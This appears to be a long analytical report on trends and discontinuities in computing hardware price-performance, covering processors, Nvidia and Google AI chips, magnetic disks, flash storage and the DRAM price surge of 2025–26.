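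Forecasts of price-performance would have failed nearly as badly as forecasts of clock speed, although people often cite price-performance as the measure that kept improving. Extending the Bennett Institute's average growth for 2000–05 to 2015 gives a figure about 11 times too high. Price-performance still rose about eightfold over the ten years, while clock speed gained about a fifth. Both changes are breaks in slope, without a jump or a general reversal. Using a short, fast period as the baseline makes the break in price-performance look larger, just as using 1986–2003 does for processor performance.

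Buyers did not all share in the remaining growth. From 2005 to 2022, price-performance on whole-number calculations rose about 28-fold by the rate score, but only about sixfold by the speed score. A company serving millions of separate web requests could use nearly all of the first gain. Someone waiting for one long sequential calculation got the second at best, because even speed tests can make some use of several cores. (Over the full period from 2000 the difference is much larger, but more than half of it arose before 2005, when few processors had more than one core, so it is hard to attribute to the end of Dennard scaling.)

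The slowdown also made more specialised chips worth designing. A specialised chip does one kind of calculation faster than an ordinary processor, but it loses that lead as ordinary processors improve. At 48% growth a year, ordinary processors made up a twofold lead in 1.8 years, while at 8% they need nine. Thompson estimates that this slowdown cuts the number of units needed to justify a specialised chip from about a million to 81,000 if the chip has a twofold advantage, and from 83,000 to 15,000 if it has a hundredfold advantage.

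## Graphics chips, lower precision and specialised AI hardware

AI has created a very large market for specialised chips. Most of them are graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies originally built to draw images. Others, such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), were designed for AI from the start. Estimates of how fast the price-performance of specialised chips has grown range from 15% to 49% a year, depending on the period and on how researchers count lower-precision calculations.

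### Matrix arithmetic in parallel

A neural network stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers called weights. Running the network consists mostly of multiplying matrices of weights by matrices of inputs. Each entry in the product is a sum that does not depend on the other entries. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices involves a million such sums, so a chip can work on thousands of them at once. Very little of the work has to run in sequence, so Amdahl's law limits the speedup from parallel hardware much less for AI than for most programs.

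Matrix multiplication also uses each number many times. Those two matrices hold two million numbers, but multiplying them takes two billion operations, or 1,000 for every number the chip fetches from memory. This reuse saves a lot of time because fetching a number takes far longer than multiplying it.

The basic step is a multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, and so counts as two operations. An ordinary GPU core performs one multiply-accumulate per clock tick. In 2017 Nvidia's V100 chip added tensor cores, which do many at once. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the first tensor core multiplied two 4-by-4 matrices and added a third to the product in a single tick. Each of the 16 entries in the final matrix needs four multiply-accumulates, so the core completed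 64 per tick, or 128 operations. Later versions take larger matrices.

A TPU uses a bigger grid of multiply-accumulate units. The weights stay in the grid while the inputs move across it, one cell per clock cycle. Each cell multiplies its weight by the incoming input, adds the product to a partial sum from its neighbour, and passes the sum on. Once the grid is full, every cell computes on every cycle, and the partial sums never have to go back to memory.

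Shorter numbers speed this up further. A 16-bit number takes half as much memory as a 32-bit one and half as long to move. It also needs a smaller multiplier, so more multipliers fit on the chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that speed usually doubles each time the number of bits halves. But Nvidia's B300 runs about 3.1 times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, and 64-bit calculations typically run at a sixteenth of the 32-bit speed or less, because designers give them little space on the chip.

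### Nvidia's chips from 2016 to 2026

The table gives peak speeds in trillions of operations per second. FP16, FP8 and FP4 are floating-point formats with 16, 8 and 4 bits. Some of the speeds for the A100, H100 and Blackwell chips are approximate because they are derived from Epoch AI's price-performance data or from the usual doubling.

| Chip | Year | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 | Price per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
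| P100 | 2016 | 19 | – | – | $5,700 |
| A100 | 2020 | 310 | – | – | $10,000–15,000 in 2022–23 |
| H100 | 2022 | 1,000 | 2,000 | – | $34,000, later about $26,000 |
| GB200 (Blackwell) | 2024 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | $33,000–42,000 |
| GB300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 2025 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | $38,000–49,000 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | about $55,000 |

Nvidia rarely publishes prices for these chips, so most of the prices given here are estimates. Epoch AI based the A100 and Blackwell ranges on press reports, analysts' figures and statements by Nvidia's chief executive. The price for Rubin, the newest generation on sale, comes from analysts at the research firm Bernstein, as reported in 卜's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. By December 2026 Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month, each with 72 Rubin chips, according to *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026).

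Advertised speeds can be higher than those in the table. Nvidia also lists 50,000 trillion FP4 operations per second for Rubin, a figure that assumes sparsity. Recent tensor cores can skip part of the work if at least two of every four consecutive numbers are zero, but many calculations don't have that pattern.

Comparisons between chip generations often mix number formats. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (updated in November 2026) says the H100 provides 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100. At the listed prices, that implies the H100 performs about 1,900 trillion operations per second, which matches its speed with 8-bit numbers. If both chips use 16-bit numbers, the gain is about ninefold.

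"Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, mixes formats even more. Its 1,000-fold gain in speed between 2016 and 2024 comes from comparing the P100's 16-bit speed with the B200's 4-bit speed, including sparsity. Lower precision accounts for a factor of four and sparsity for a factor of two, which leaves a gain of about 130-fold before adjusting for the B200's higher price.

### Counting bit-operations

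Epoch AI's main series counts bit-operations to correct for differences in number format. The H100 scores the same with 16-bit and 8-bit numbers:

1,000 trillion × 16 = 2,000 trillion × 8 = 16,000 trillion bit-operations per second.

US export rules use the same measure and take a chip's highest score in any format. The first version, in 2022, restricted chips that scored at least 4,800 trillion and had fast links to other chips. The A100 scores just under 5,000 trillion.

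Halving the number of bits therefore raises a chip's score only if its speed more than doubles. The GB300 scores 40,000 trillion with 8-bit numbers and 60,000 trillion with 4-bit numbers, and Epoch AI uses the higher score. The measure assumes that two 8-bit operations are worth one 16-bit operation. This undervalues 8-bit operations for programs that run equally well with 8 bits, and overvalues them for programs that don't run properly with 8 bits.

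The choice matters even for a single pair of chips. By Epoch AI's estimate, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation. Over those nine years, price-performance grew by

- 74% a year if every operation counts equally, whatever its length;
- 49% a year in bit-operations;
- 42% a year with 16-bit numbers on both chips.

The 49% happens to equal Epoch AI's estimate for average purchases from 2023 to 2025. Growth since 2023 therefore doesn't look faster than in the previous decade, though two chips are weak evidence of a trend.

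### What the trend studies found

AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) is the source of the slow rate, a tenfold gain every 10 to 16 years. It plotted peak 32-bit speed against launch price for the cheapest GPUs. As a check, it used archived rankings from Passmark, a website that tests GPUs with its own benchmark, and found a tenfold gain every 12 years. The agreement is reassuring because Passmark measures actual performance, but the data were poor. Grace (2017), who summarised the work, warned that noise could hide half an order of magnitude, or roughly a threefold change, which is about the gain expected over the six years studied at the 12-year rate.

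Later estimates draw on more chips, and they show faster growth.

| Hardware | Period | Measure per dollar | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest GPUs | 2011–17 | 32-bit speed | 15–26% | 3.0–4.8 years |
| 470 GPUs of all kinds | 2006–21 | 32-bit speed | 33% | 2.5 years |
| Nvidia data-centre GPUs | 2007–25 | 32-bit speed | 31% | 2.5 years |
| Nvidia data-centre GPUs | 2007–25 | 16-bit speed | 41% | 2.0 years |
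| Average AI chip purchase | 2023–25 | Bit-operations | 49% | 1.7 years |

The growth rates rise from the top of the table to the bottom, mostly because the studies measured different things. In both large datasets, 32-bit price-performance grew by close to 30% a year. The rate also depends on which chips are in the sample. Among the 470 GPUs, price-performance doubled every 2.95 years for the fastest chips of their time and every 2.07 years for those that machine-learning researchers typically used.

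The two rows for Nvidia's data-centre chips come from Del Sozzo and colleagues, who collected data on 102 models but could not find a price for about a third of them. Chips made before 2016 had no 16-bit circuits, so the 16-bit series uses their 32-bit speeds. That series includes a one-time doubling when 16-bit circuits arrived, which adds about 4% a year when spread over 18 years. Prices are not adjusted for inflation. Without that adjustment, Epoch AI's rate for recent purchases is 45%. Its inflation-adjusted 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66%, which includes 41%.

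Del Sozzo and colleagues report that earlier Epoch AI studies found growth of only 30% in 16-bit price-performance. That is lower than their own figure mainly because those studies tracked tensor cores and ordinary cores separately, whereas they switched to tensor-core speeds as soon as chips had them. Separate series leave out the gain from moving from ordinary cores to tensor cores. The combined series is the better guide for AI, since buyers did get that gain, but price-performance improved much less for programs that cannot use tensor cores.

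Programs that mostly wait for data gained even less. The speed at which a chip can read its main memory, per dollar, rose by only 7.8% a year over the same 18 years, doubling every nine years. The P100 could perform about 50 operations in the time it took to fetch one 16-bit number, while Rubin can perform about 900 in the time it takes to fetch one 4-bit number. Large matrix multiplications can keep Rubin busy, but many other calculations leave it waiting for data.

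### The Blackwell spurt

Epoch AI's quarterly data show that the 49% average combines a period of little growth with one of very fast growth. Epoch AI calculates each quarter's average from its estimates of spending and price-performance.

| Quarter | Blackwell's share of spending | Trillion bit-operations per second per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 0% | 0.56 |
| Spring 2024 | 0% | 0.60 |
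| Summer 2024 | 0% | 0.63 |
| Late 2024 | 20% | 0.79 |
| Early 2025 | 47% | 0.98 |
| Spring 2025 | 60% | 1.20 |
| Summer 2025 | 72% | 1.39 |
| Late 2025 | 79% | 1.42 |

Average performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, because most of the money went to H100s, whose price fell slowly. US export rules also held the average down. Nvidia made a weaker chip for China, the H20, which offered about a third as much performance per dollar as the H100. The H20 accounted for a tenth of spending in spring 2024, and without it that quarter's average would have been 8% higher.

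The average more than doubled from summer 2024 to summer 2025, as Blackwell replaced older chips, but rose by only 2% in the last quarter of 2025. This is what one would expect if price-performance improves mainly when a new generation replaces an old one.

The 91% gain from 2024 to 2025 equals ln(1.91) / 0.399 ≈ 1.6 years of progress at the fitted rate, which put 2025 about seven months ahead of the trend.

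Part of the 91% gain for 2025 depends on how Epoch AI scored the chips. The GB300 has more memory than the GB200, but it costs more and is no faster with 8-bit numbers. Its higher score comes entirely from its 4-bit speed. If Epoch AI had scored it on its 8-bit speed, the gain would have been about 66%.

On the other hand, Epoch AI's price estimates may be too high. It calculates sales by dividing Nvidia's revenue by estimated prices, which gives 2.5 million Blackwell chips up to October 2025, but Nvidia's chief executive put the number at three million. If the price estimates explain the whole gap, Blackwell chips were about 15% cheaper than Epoch AI assumes, and their price-performance was about 18% better.

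### Whether Rubin will bring another spurt

Rubin could repeat the pattern. Nvidia expected it to make up about 20% of its data-centre revenue in the third quarter of its financial year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. Blackwell had about the same share of all AI chip spending in late 2024, when the last spurt began.

The size of the gain will depend on both the price and the number format. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reports that a Rubin chip is 3.5 times as fast as the GB200 for training with 4-bit numbers. At Bernstein's price of $55,000, against about $37,000 for the GB200, price-performance rises 2.4-fold. *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Rack Estimated To Cost $21 Million* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports Bank of America's estimates of $6 million for a full Rubin rack and $3 million for a Blackwell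 rack. At those prices, which have doubled partly because memory is more expensive, the gain is only 1.75-fold.

At the trend rate of 49% a year, those gains would take 2.2 and 1.4 years. The two generations went into volume production about two years apart, so Rubin is roughly on trend or somewhat behind it. For 16-bit calculations, Rubin is only 1.6 times as fast as the GB200, so a buyer gets between 20% less and 8% more computing per dollar.

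Early tests on real work look much better. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) report in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* that engineering samples running the language model DeepSeek R1 delivered five times as much performance per dollar as GB200 racks. Running a large language model depends heavily on memory, software and the links between chips, none of which peak speed measures. But the result covers only one model and is not comparable with the 49% trend, which tracks only peak speed.

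### How large a jump the first tensor cores made

In 2017 the V100's tensor cores made it 5.1 times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic as AMD's best data-centre chip of that year, which had no matrix units. If the AMD chip was on trend, the whole factor of 5.1 is a gain over trend, because the two chips came out in the same year. The number of years of progress this gain represents again depends on the baseline.

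| Assumed earlier trend | Years of progress in a 5.1-fold gain |
|---|---|
| Speed of Nvidia's fastest chips, 69% a year | 3.1 |
| 32-bit price-performance of 470 GPUs, 33% a year | 5.8 |
| AI Impacts, tenfold every 10 to 16 years | 7.1–11.3 |

The 69% rate understates the jump because it includes the tensor cores themselves. AI Impacts' rate is the only one based entirely on the years up to 2017. At that rate, the jump comes close to or exceeds the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity. However, the factor of 5.1 compares speed, not speed per dollar. If the V100 cost twice as much as the AMD chip, the jump in price-performance shrinks to between 3.3 and 6.5 years.

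Tensor cores were therefore a noticeable jump in one kind of calculation, probably equal to several years of ordinary progress. AMD added its own matrix units in 2020, and by 2025 its best chip was 12% faster than Nvidia's at 16-bit arithmetic.

The long-run growth rate of price-performance may also have risen, in addition to the jump. With 16-bit numbers, price-performance grew 42% a year from the P100 to the GB300, well above the 15% to 26% that AI Impacts found for 2011 to 2017. However, these figures cover different number formats and different kinds of GPU.

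### Why precision cuts run out

Sixteen bits can represent at most 65,536 different values, eight bits 256, four bits 16, two bits four and one bit two. Even if a network could work with single bits and speed doubled each time the number of bits was halved, going from four bits to one would only quadruple speed, which equals about 3.5 years of progress at 49% a year. Epoch AI sees little or no room to go below today's 8-bit and 4-bit formats. Del Sozzo and colleagues also call further cuts implausible, for physical and functional reasons.

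Short numbers cause more problems in training than in running a finished model. Each training step changes the weights by very small amounts, and a coarse format can round these changes away. Chips reduce the problem by mixing formats. Even the first tensor cores could multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the products in 32 bits, which kept rounding errors from accumulating in the sum. Nvidia now lists a 4-bit training speed for Rubin that is twice its 8-bit speed, but this doesn't show that a model trained with 4-bit numbers is as good as one trained with longer ones.

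AI chips have also gained speed by giving up other abilities, and each ability can be given up only once. Nvidia's best chips have become slower at 64-bit arithmetic since the H100 in 2022, because designers now use the space for shorter number formats. Scientists who need 64-bit precision therefore lost speed on Nvidia's chips in the same years that AI buyers saw their fastest gains. In 2025 AMD's best chip was 63 times as fast as Nvidia's in 64-bit arithmetic.

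### Chips priced at cost

In late 2025 Google's TPU v6e offered about 2.5 times as many bit-operations per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Epoch AI estimates what Google pays for the chip by adding the margin of its supplier, Broadcom, to the production cost, and includes no margin for Google itself. If Google resold the chips at a gross margin of 60%, their advantage over the GB300 would disappear, and Epoch AI puts Nvidia's gross margin on GPUs at about 75%. The comparison therefore shows that a company able to design its own chips can get computing much more cheaply than one that has to buy from Nvidia, but not that the TPU is the better technology.

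The pricing method can reverse the ranking of TPUs and GPUs. In 2017 AI Impacts judged TPUs by their rental price on Google's cloud and found them substantially more expensive than GPUs.

Pricing at cost has less effect on the growth rate, because most spending goes to Nvidia's chips. Leaving out Google's TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 lowers the 2025 gain from 91% to about 81%. Also scoring the GB300 on its 8-bit speed lowers the gain further, to about 52%, close to the fitted trend of 49%.

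## Magnetic disks and flash storage

Disk makers have kept the spinning magnetic disk for 70 years while repeatedly changing how they write and read the bits on it. A square inch of disk now holds about a billion times as many bits as on the first model, which IBM sold in 1956. Annual growth in density ranged from about 8% to 100%, and no change in recording method produced a clear jump.

### How a disk stores a bit

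A disk drive contains rotating platters with a thin magnetic coating. According to IEEE's *Disk drives*, the write head is a coil around a magnetic core, and its field magnetises a tiny region of the coating in one of two directions, which represent 0 and 1. A read head detects the direction as the region passes beneath it.

A magnetic disk stores bits along circular tracks. Its areal density, the number of bits per square inch, is the bits per inch of track multiplied by the tracks per inch. The Computer History Museum's *2014* gives 100 × 20 = 2,000 for IBM's first disk, the RAMAC, and 4,040 × 192, or about 780,000, for the IBM 3330 of 1971. Platters, motors and heads cost roughly the same however many bits they handle, so doubling the density can nearly halve the cost of storing a byte.

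### The limits each method removed

The size of the head limited how narrow a region it could magnetise. Makers solved this with thin-film heads, formed by lithography like the circuits on a chip.

Smaller bits also gave a weaker signal. Early drives used the same coil for reading and writing, and a passing bit produced only a small voltage in it. Magnetoresistive read heads, which date from 1990, contain a material whose electrical resistance changes in a magnetic field. StorageNewsletter's *History (1990): MR Read Head HDD Introduced* (2018) explains that these heads can produce a much larger signal. Giant magnetoresistive heads, which followed in 1997, use layered materials that respond even more strongly, which let them read even smaller bits.

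The next limit was heat. If the magnetic grains that make up a bit are too small, heat can randomly flip them and corrupt the data. The IEEE Magnetics Society's *The Evolution and Revolutions in Disk Drive Recording* puts this limit at roughly 100 gigabits per square inch for bits that lie flat along the surface. Perpendicular recording, which went on sale in 2005, stands the bits upright. An upright grain can be narrow and still contain enough material to resist heat, which allowed almost ten times the density.

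By 2023 perpendicular recording was itself close to a limit, at about 1.2 terabits per square inch, according to the Computer History Museum's *2023*. Coatings whose magnetisation is harder to flip were available, but the head's field was too weak to write on them. Heat-assisted recording solves this by heating each spot as it writes, which briefly makes the coating easy to magnetise. The spot then cools, typically in less than a nanosecond. Engineers at RCA filed a patent on the principle in 1954. Seagate began work on it in the late 1990s and showed a prototype in 2012, but the drives had little effect on the market until 2025.

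### Density growth and the search for jumps

The table combines the museum's early rates with rates for 1988 to 2014 from *Prices for Data Storage Equipment and the State of IT Innovation*, by the Federal Reserve economist Byrne (2015). The last row comes from a survey by IBM's Lauhoff (2026). Prices are not adjusted for inflation.

| Period | Yearly growth in density | Yearly growth in bytes per dollar | New method |
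|---|---|---|---|
| 1956–71 | 50% | – | – |
| 1971 to about 1990 | 25% | – | Thin-film heads |
| 1988–96 | 60% | 67% | Magnetoresistive heads |
| 1996–2003 | 100% | 104% | Giant magnetoresistive heads |
| 2003–10 | 30% | 52% | Perpendicular recording |
| 2010–14 | 10% | 15% | – |
| 2012–25 | 8.5% | 15% | Heat-assisted recording |

The disk of 1971 held 780,000 bits per square inch. At 25% growth a year, the rate Tom's Hardware gives for the whole period up to the early 1990s, it would have held only about 57,000.

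The acceleration of the 1990s is a break in the trend. *Disk Drive Science* credits it to the new read heads and argues that without them, solid-state memory would have overtaken disks and left disks with niche uses. This explanation is plausible, but Byrne's 60% rate starts two years before the first magnetoresistive head, and these periods are dated too roughly to establish the cause.

Perpendicular recording arrived while growth in density was slowing. Density rose from just over 100 gigabits per square inch in 2005 to about 500 in 2010, or 38% a year, without a sudden jump. The new method let growth continue past the old limit, but at far below the pace of the late 1990s. If density had kept doubling every year, as it did from 1996 to 2003, it would have reached 20 times the actual figure by 2010.

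Heat-assisted recording comes closest to a jump, because the earlier trend was so slow. At 8% a year, a density 2.2 times the trend would count as a ten-year jump. Lauhoff (2025) put disk density at about 1,800 gigabits per square inch in 2024, and the 2026 survey gives about 2,130 for 2025. That is a rise of 18% in a year, and the jump is

ln(1.18 / 1.08) / ln(1.08) ≈ 1.2 years.

Even this increase in density may only make up for earlier slow growth. The first disk with a terabit per square inch appeared in 2014, and growth of 8% a year from then would have brought density to 2,330 gigabits per square inch by 2025. Buyers gained less than the density figures suggest, since the price per terabyte fell only from $16 to $15.

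### Cost per gigabyte since 1956

McCallum's record of disk prices is the longest consistent one. Our World in Data's *Historical price of disk drives* (2024) describes his figures as generally the lowest prices he could find at each date. The figures below for 1988 to 2010 are approximate because they are calculated backwards from his 2015 price using Byrne's yearly rates. The 1956 price is for the RAMAC, and the 2026 price is for one cheap 24-terabyte disk.

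| Year | Price per gigabyte |
|---|---|
| 1956 | about $10 million |
| 1988 | $10,000 |
| 1996 | $170 |
| 2003 | $1.20 |
| 2010 | $0.06 |
| 2015 | $0.032 |
| January 2026 | $0.021 |

DigiPen's *Cost Comparisons*, which draws on a buyer's own records, lists a 200-megabyte disk that cost $1,000 in 1990, or $5,000 per gigabyte. The reconstructed series gives about $3,700 per gigabyte for that year, which is reasonably close given that the series tracks the lowest prices.

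Disk bytes per dollar grew by about 24% a year from 1956 to 1988 and 60% a year from 1988 to 2015. AI Impacts' *Costs of information storage* (2015) reports a steadier trend, with storage prices falling tenfold every 4.6 years over both the previous 30 years and the previous 60. But its 60-year chart mixes several kinds of storage. It shows prices falling by 13 powers of ten, so it must start with storage about 30,000 times as expensive per byte as the RAMAC. The price per byte of disks alone fell by 8.5 powers of ten from 1956 to 2015, or tenfold every 6.9 years.

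Byrne's data on large storage systems also show that the rate of price decline depends heavily on the unit. Between 2002 and 2014, the price per terabyte fell by 27.8% a year, but the price per machine fell by only 5.7% a year because buyers took most of the gain as extra capacity.

### The Thailand floods

In October 2011, floods in Thailand destroyed some disk factories, and Byrne reports that disk prices rose by 63% in 2012. AI Impacts found in 2015 that prices had not fallen substantially since 2011. In 2014, Muehlhauser and Rieber attributed the slowdown in price declines to the floods, and contrasted it with processor clock speeds, which had stopped rising because of physical limits.

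Later prices do not support that explanation. If the floods had been the only problem, prices should have returned to their old trend once the factories recovered. Backblaze's *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte* (2022), based on the cloud storage company's purchases of 265,000 disks, reports that the market was back to normal during 2013. Yet Lauhoff's figures show disk prices falling by only 13% a year from 2012 to 2025, compared with 34% before 2010. Because prices were unusually high in 2012, even 13% probably overstates the underlying rate of decline.

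Backblaze's own costs fell from 11.4 cents per gigabyte in 2009 to 1.4 cents in November 2022. The company reports this as a fall of about 0.5% a month, but it got that figure by dividing the total percentage fall by the number of months. The compound rate of decline is 1.2% a month, or 14% a year, close to Lauhoff's rate.

Slower density growth, which began before the floods, explains a large part of the change. If prices had kept falling by 34% a year, the 2014 price would have been 19% of the 2010 price. It was about 57%, three times as high. Over those four years, growth of 30% a year would have multiplied density by 2.9, but density grew by 10% a year, which multiplied it by 1.5. If cost is inversely proportional to density, slower density growth accounts for a factor of nearly two in the threefold price difference, and everything else accounts for a factor of about 1.5.

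Mergers may have caused the rest. *Mergers and Innovation* (Bennato, Davies and colleagues, 2019) studied three deals that reduced the number of disk makers from five to three in 2011 and 2012. The two largest deals took effect at about the time of the floods, though companies had announced them earlier, so price data alone cannot separate the effects of the mergers from those of the floods. The paper found that Seagate afterwards spent more on research, launched more products and reduced the cost of its disks to users, while the evidence for Western Digital was mixed. This is evidence against a general collapse of innovation, though fewer competitors may still have kept prices higher.

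The floods affected the prices of large storage systems much less. The Federal Reserve's price index for these systems rose 7% from the third quarter of 2011 to the first quarter of 2012, and fell below its earlier level within a year. The index's largest reversal, a 59% rise between the third quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2024, was unrelated to the floods, and the index had lost most of that increase by mid-2025.

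### How flash stores more bits

Flash memory has no moving parts. Each cell is a transistor with an extra gate surrounded by insulation, and electrons trapped on that gate raise the voltage at which the transistor turns on. The chip reads the cell by testing that voltage. The charge stays in place without power, so a solid-state drive (SSD) made from flash can replace a magnetic disk.

A flash cell can hold several bits if the chip can distinguish enough levels of charge. Storing *n* bits takes 2^*n* levels, so one bit needs two levels, three bits need eight and four bits need 16. Each added bit doubles the number of levels but increases capacity by a smaller percentage. Going from one bit to two doubles capacity, while going from four to five adds only 25%.

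Makers also stack cells in layers, which fits more bits into each square inch of chip without shrinking the cells. The storage blog DSHR (2025) notes that flash density grows faster than disk density because flash can expand in three dimensions. But each added layer needs more processing, so cost does not fall as fast as density rises. By Lauhoff's rates, flash became about 33 times as dense from 2012 to 2025, while its cost per byte fell by a factor of only 11. Disks became 2.9 times as dense, but their cost per byte fell by a factor of six, partly because makers fitted more platters into each drive, with helium in place of air.

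### The switch from disk to flash

In 2025 flash cost about $70 per terabyte and disks about $15, so flash was 4.7 times as expensive, down from about 8.6 times in 2012. If both prices kept falling at their average rates since 2012, flash would not match disks until the late 2050s.

Many buyers switched from disks to SSDs long before the prices met. Bennato and colleagues list the main advantages of SSDs as speed, small size, low power use and resistance to shock. A disk takes several milliseconds to reach data because it has to move its head and wait for the platter to turn, while an SSD takes microseconds. By early 2025 SSDs were standard in consumer electronics, according to I-Connect007.

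Access time fell abruptly for anyone who replaced a disk with an SSD. Bennato and colleagues report that the reading speed of disks had improved only about tenfold since 1994. If that took roughly 24 years, a hundredfold cut in access time equals about 48 years of progress at the same rate. The comparison is rough because reading speed and access time are different measures. SSDs were already on sale in 1994, so the fastest product available had this faster access time years before most people bought an SSD.

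Cost per byte did not jump, because disks remained the cheapest option. In the envelope model, flash has not yet overtaken disks on cost per byte, although it is faster. Laptop buyers who switched from disks to flash got fewer bytes per dollar.

Data centres still keep most of their bulk data on disks. Lauhoff's surveys show that shipped disk capacity rose 34% in 2025, to about 1,645 exabytes (billions of gigabytes), while shipped flash capacity rose 15%, to about 1,000. Disks' share of shipped capacity had fallen sharply since 2008 but began to recover in 2024, according to DSHR (2026).

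### Prices in the 2026 shortage

Demand from AI data centres then made both kinds of storage more expensive. In late November 2025 a 26-terabyte external disk sold for $250, or just under one cent per gigabyte. By January 2026 a 24-terabyte disk cost $500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hard drive prices have surged by an average of 46 percent*. Disk prices rose by an average of 46% over the four months from September, and Club386's *HDD prices climb 46% in just four months* lists increases ranging from 23% for one 16-terabyte model to 56% for a 24-terabyte one. Tech4Gamers' *Hard Drive Supply Shortages Get Even Worse* reports a further 10% rise in the second quarter of 2026.

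The September 2026 prices below come from Gear Live's *A 2TB SSD Now Costs $400* (2026), except those for the 4-terabyte SSD, which come from *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* (Burke, Williams and Thang, 2026).

| Product | Earlier price | September 2026 | Latest price per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 TB disk | $120 in 2025 | $240 | $0.06 |
| 8 TB disk | $200 in 2025 | $400 | $0.05 |
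| 2 TB SSD | $120–200 in 2025 | almost $400 | $0.20 |
| 4 TB SSD | $390 in 2024 | $1,100 | $0.28 |

Disk prices usually fall 13% a year, so a doubling in price undoes about five years of progress. Burke and colleagues found that the average price of fast 2-terabyte SSDs had risen 137% in a year. Because flash prices fall faster than disk prices, that rise undoes about 4.6 years of progress.

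## Memory chips and the price reversal of 2025 and 2026

The shortage that raised disk and flash prices in 2026 had an even larger effect on DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the working memory of computers and phones. A standard DRAM chip cost about six times as much in October 2026 as a year earlier, although manufacturers were still just as able to make it.

### One transistor and one capacitor

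A DRAM cell stores one bit as electric charge on a capacitor, which consists of two conducting surfaces with a thin insulator between them. A transistor connects the capacitor to a wire called the bitline, which many cells share. To read the cell, the chip sets the bitline to half the supply voltage *V* and turns the transistor on. Charge then flows between the two, and the voltage on the bitline moves up or down by

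(*V*/2) × *C*cell / (*C*cell + *C*line),

where *C*cell and *C*line are the capacitances of the cell and the bitline. If *V* is 1.1 volts and the bitline has four times the capacitance of the cell, the change is 0.11 volts. An amplifier detects its direction, which gives the bit. Charge also leaks away, so the chip has to rewrite every cell many times a second.

A smaller capacitor gives a weaker signal, because capacitance is proportional to surface area. Manufacturers maintained the area by making capacitors taller. Halving the width of a cylinder halves the area of its side, so its height must double to compensate, which quadruples the ratio of height to width. *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026) puts this ratio at nearly 100 to 1 in current chips, whose capacitors hold only tens of thousands of electrons. Small variations in manufacturing or temperature can now cause errors.

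As a result, density has only doubled over the past decade, compared with a hundredfold gain per decade when progress was fastest. Patel and colleagues conclude that prices now depend more on factory capacity and swings in demand than on better technology.

### Prices since 1957

AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* used McCallum's price record, which starts in 1957, before DRAM existed. The early entries include magnetic-core memory, which stored each bit in a tiny magnetic ring. From 1957 to 2018, the inflation-adjusted price per gigabyte fell by about 36% a year, or tenfold every 5.1 years, and by a factor of more than 600 billion in total.

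From 2010 the price fell by only 15% a year, or tenfold every 14 years. A second dataset, from the research firm Objective Analysis, shows falls of 33% a year from 1991 to 2019 and 12% a year from 2010. The agreement between the datasets may be weak evidence, because AI Impacts could not tell whether they shared sources.

### Earlier price cycles

Prices have swung widely around the average rates. When Windows PCs spread in 1993, the memory in a typical PC rose about fourfold, and demand exceeded supply for two years. Makers responded by planning roughly 50 new factories in 1995 and 1996, and prices then fell by more than 60%. Patel and colleagues found that later booms also tended to peak and reverse within one or two years.

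The retail prices that DigiPen recorded show four more cycles, in dollars per gigabyte.

| Start | Peak | Afterwards | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20, April 2008 | $30, April 2010 | $15, December 2010 | 1.5-fold |
| $4.25, May 2012 | $10, November 2013 | $4, May 2016 | 2.4-fold |
| $4, May 2016 | $12.50, April 2018 | $3.75, January 2020 | 3.1-fold |
| $3.75, January 2020 | $5, July 2021 | $3.15, September 2022 | 1.3-fold |

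The 2018 peak had already taken buyers back to the prices of 2011 or 2012, and it disappeared within two years.

### The rise from 2025

Large buyers negotiate contract prices with memory makers every month or quarter, and shop prices follow later. The table covers DDR5, the current standard for PCs and servers. A 16-gigabit chip holds two gigabytes.

| Product | Date | Price | Per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
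| 16-gigabit chip, contract | October 2025 | $8.70 | $4.35 |
| | September 2026 | $48 | $24 |
| | October 2026 | $52 | $26 |
| 64 GB kit, shop | July 2024 | $210 | $3.28 |
| | March 2026 | $950 | $14.84 |
| 32 GB kit, shop | September 2025 | $86 | $2.69 |
| | March 2026 | $370 | $11.56 |
| Cheapest 32 GB kit | August 2026 | $379 | $11.84 |
| Average 32 GB kit | November 2026 | $675 | $21.09 |

The first two contract prices come from TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The third comes from 东方财富网's *DRAM连续10个月刷新最高价* (2026), which reports that October was the tenth record month in a row. The shop prices up to March 2026 are one buyer's records, from Battlepenguin's *When was the last time RAM was this expensive?* (2026). Geerling's *The RAM Shortage Comes for Us All* (2025) describes a similar rise, from $209 to $650 within 2025 for the same 64-gigabyte kit. The last two rows come from Tom's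 Hardware's *One year into the AI induced RAM apocalypse* and Pritchard's *RAM Prices in 2027* (2026). One is a lowest price and the other an average, so the difference between them overstates the rise over those three months.

Shop prices in August were about half the contract price of the chips alone. Sellers were probably still using up chips they had bought earlier.

A sixfold rise undoes about 11 years of price falls at the post-2010 rate of progress, but only four years at the average rate since 1957. By the ten-year threshold that AI Impacts uses for jumps, the reversal is moderately large relative to the recent trend but too small to qualify relative to the long-term trend.

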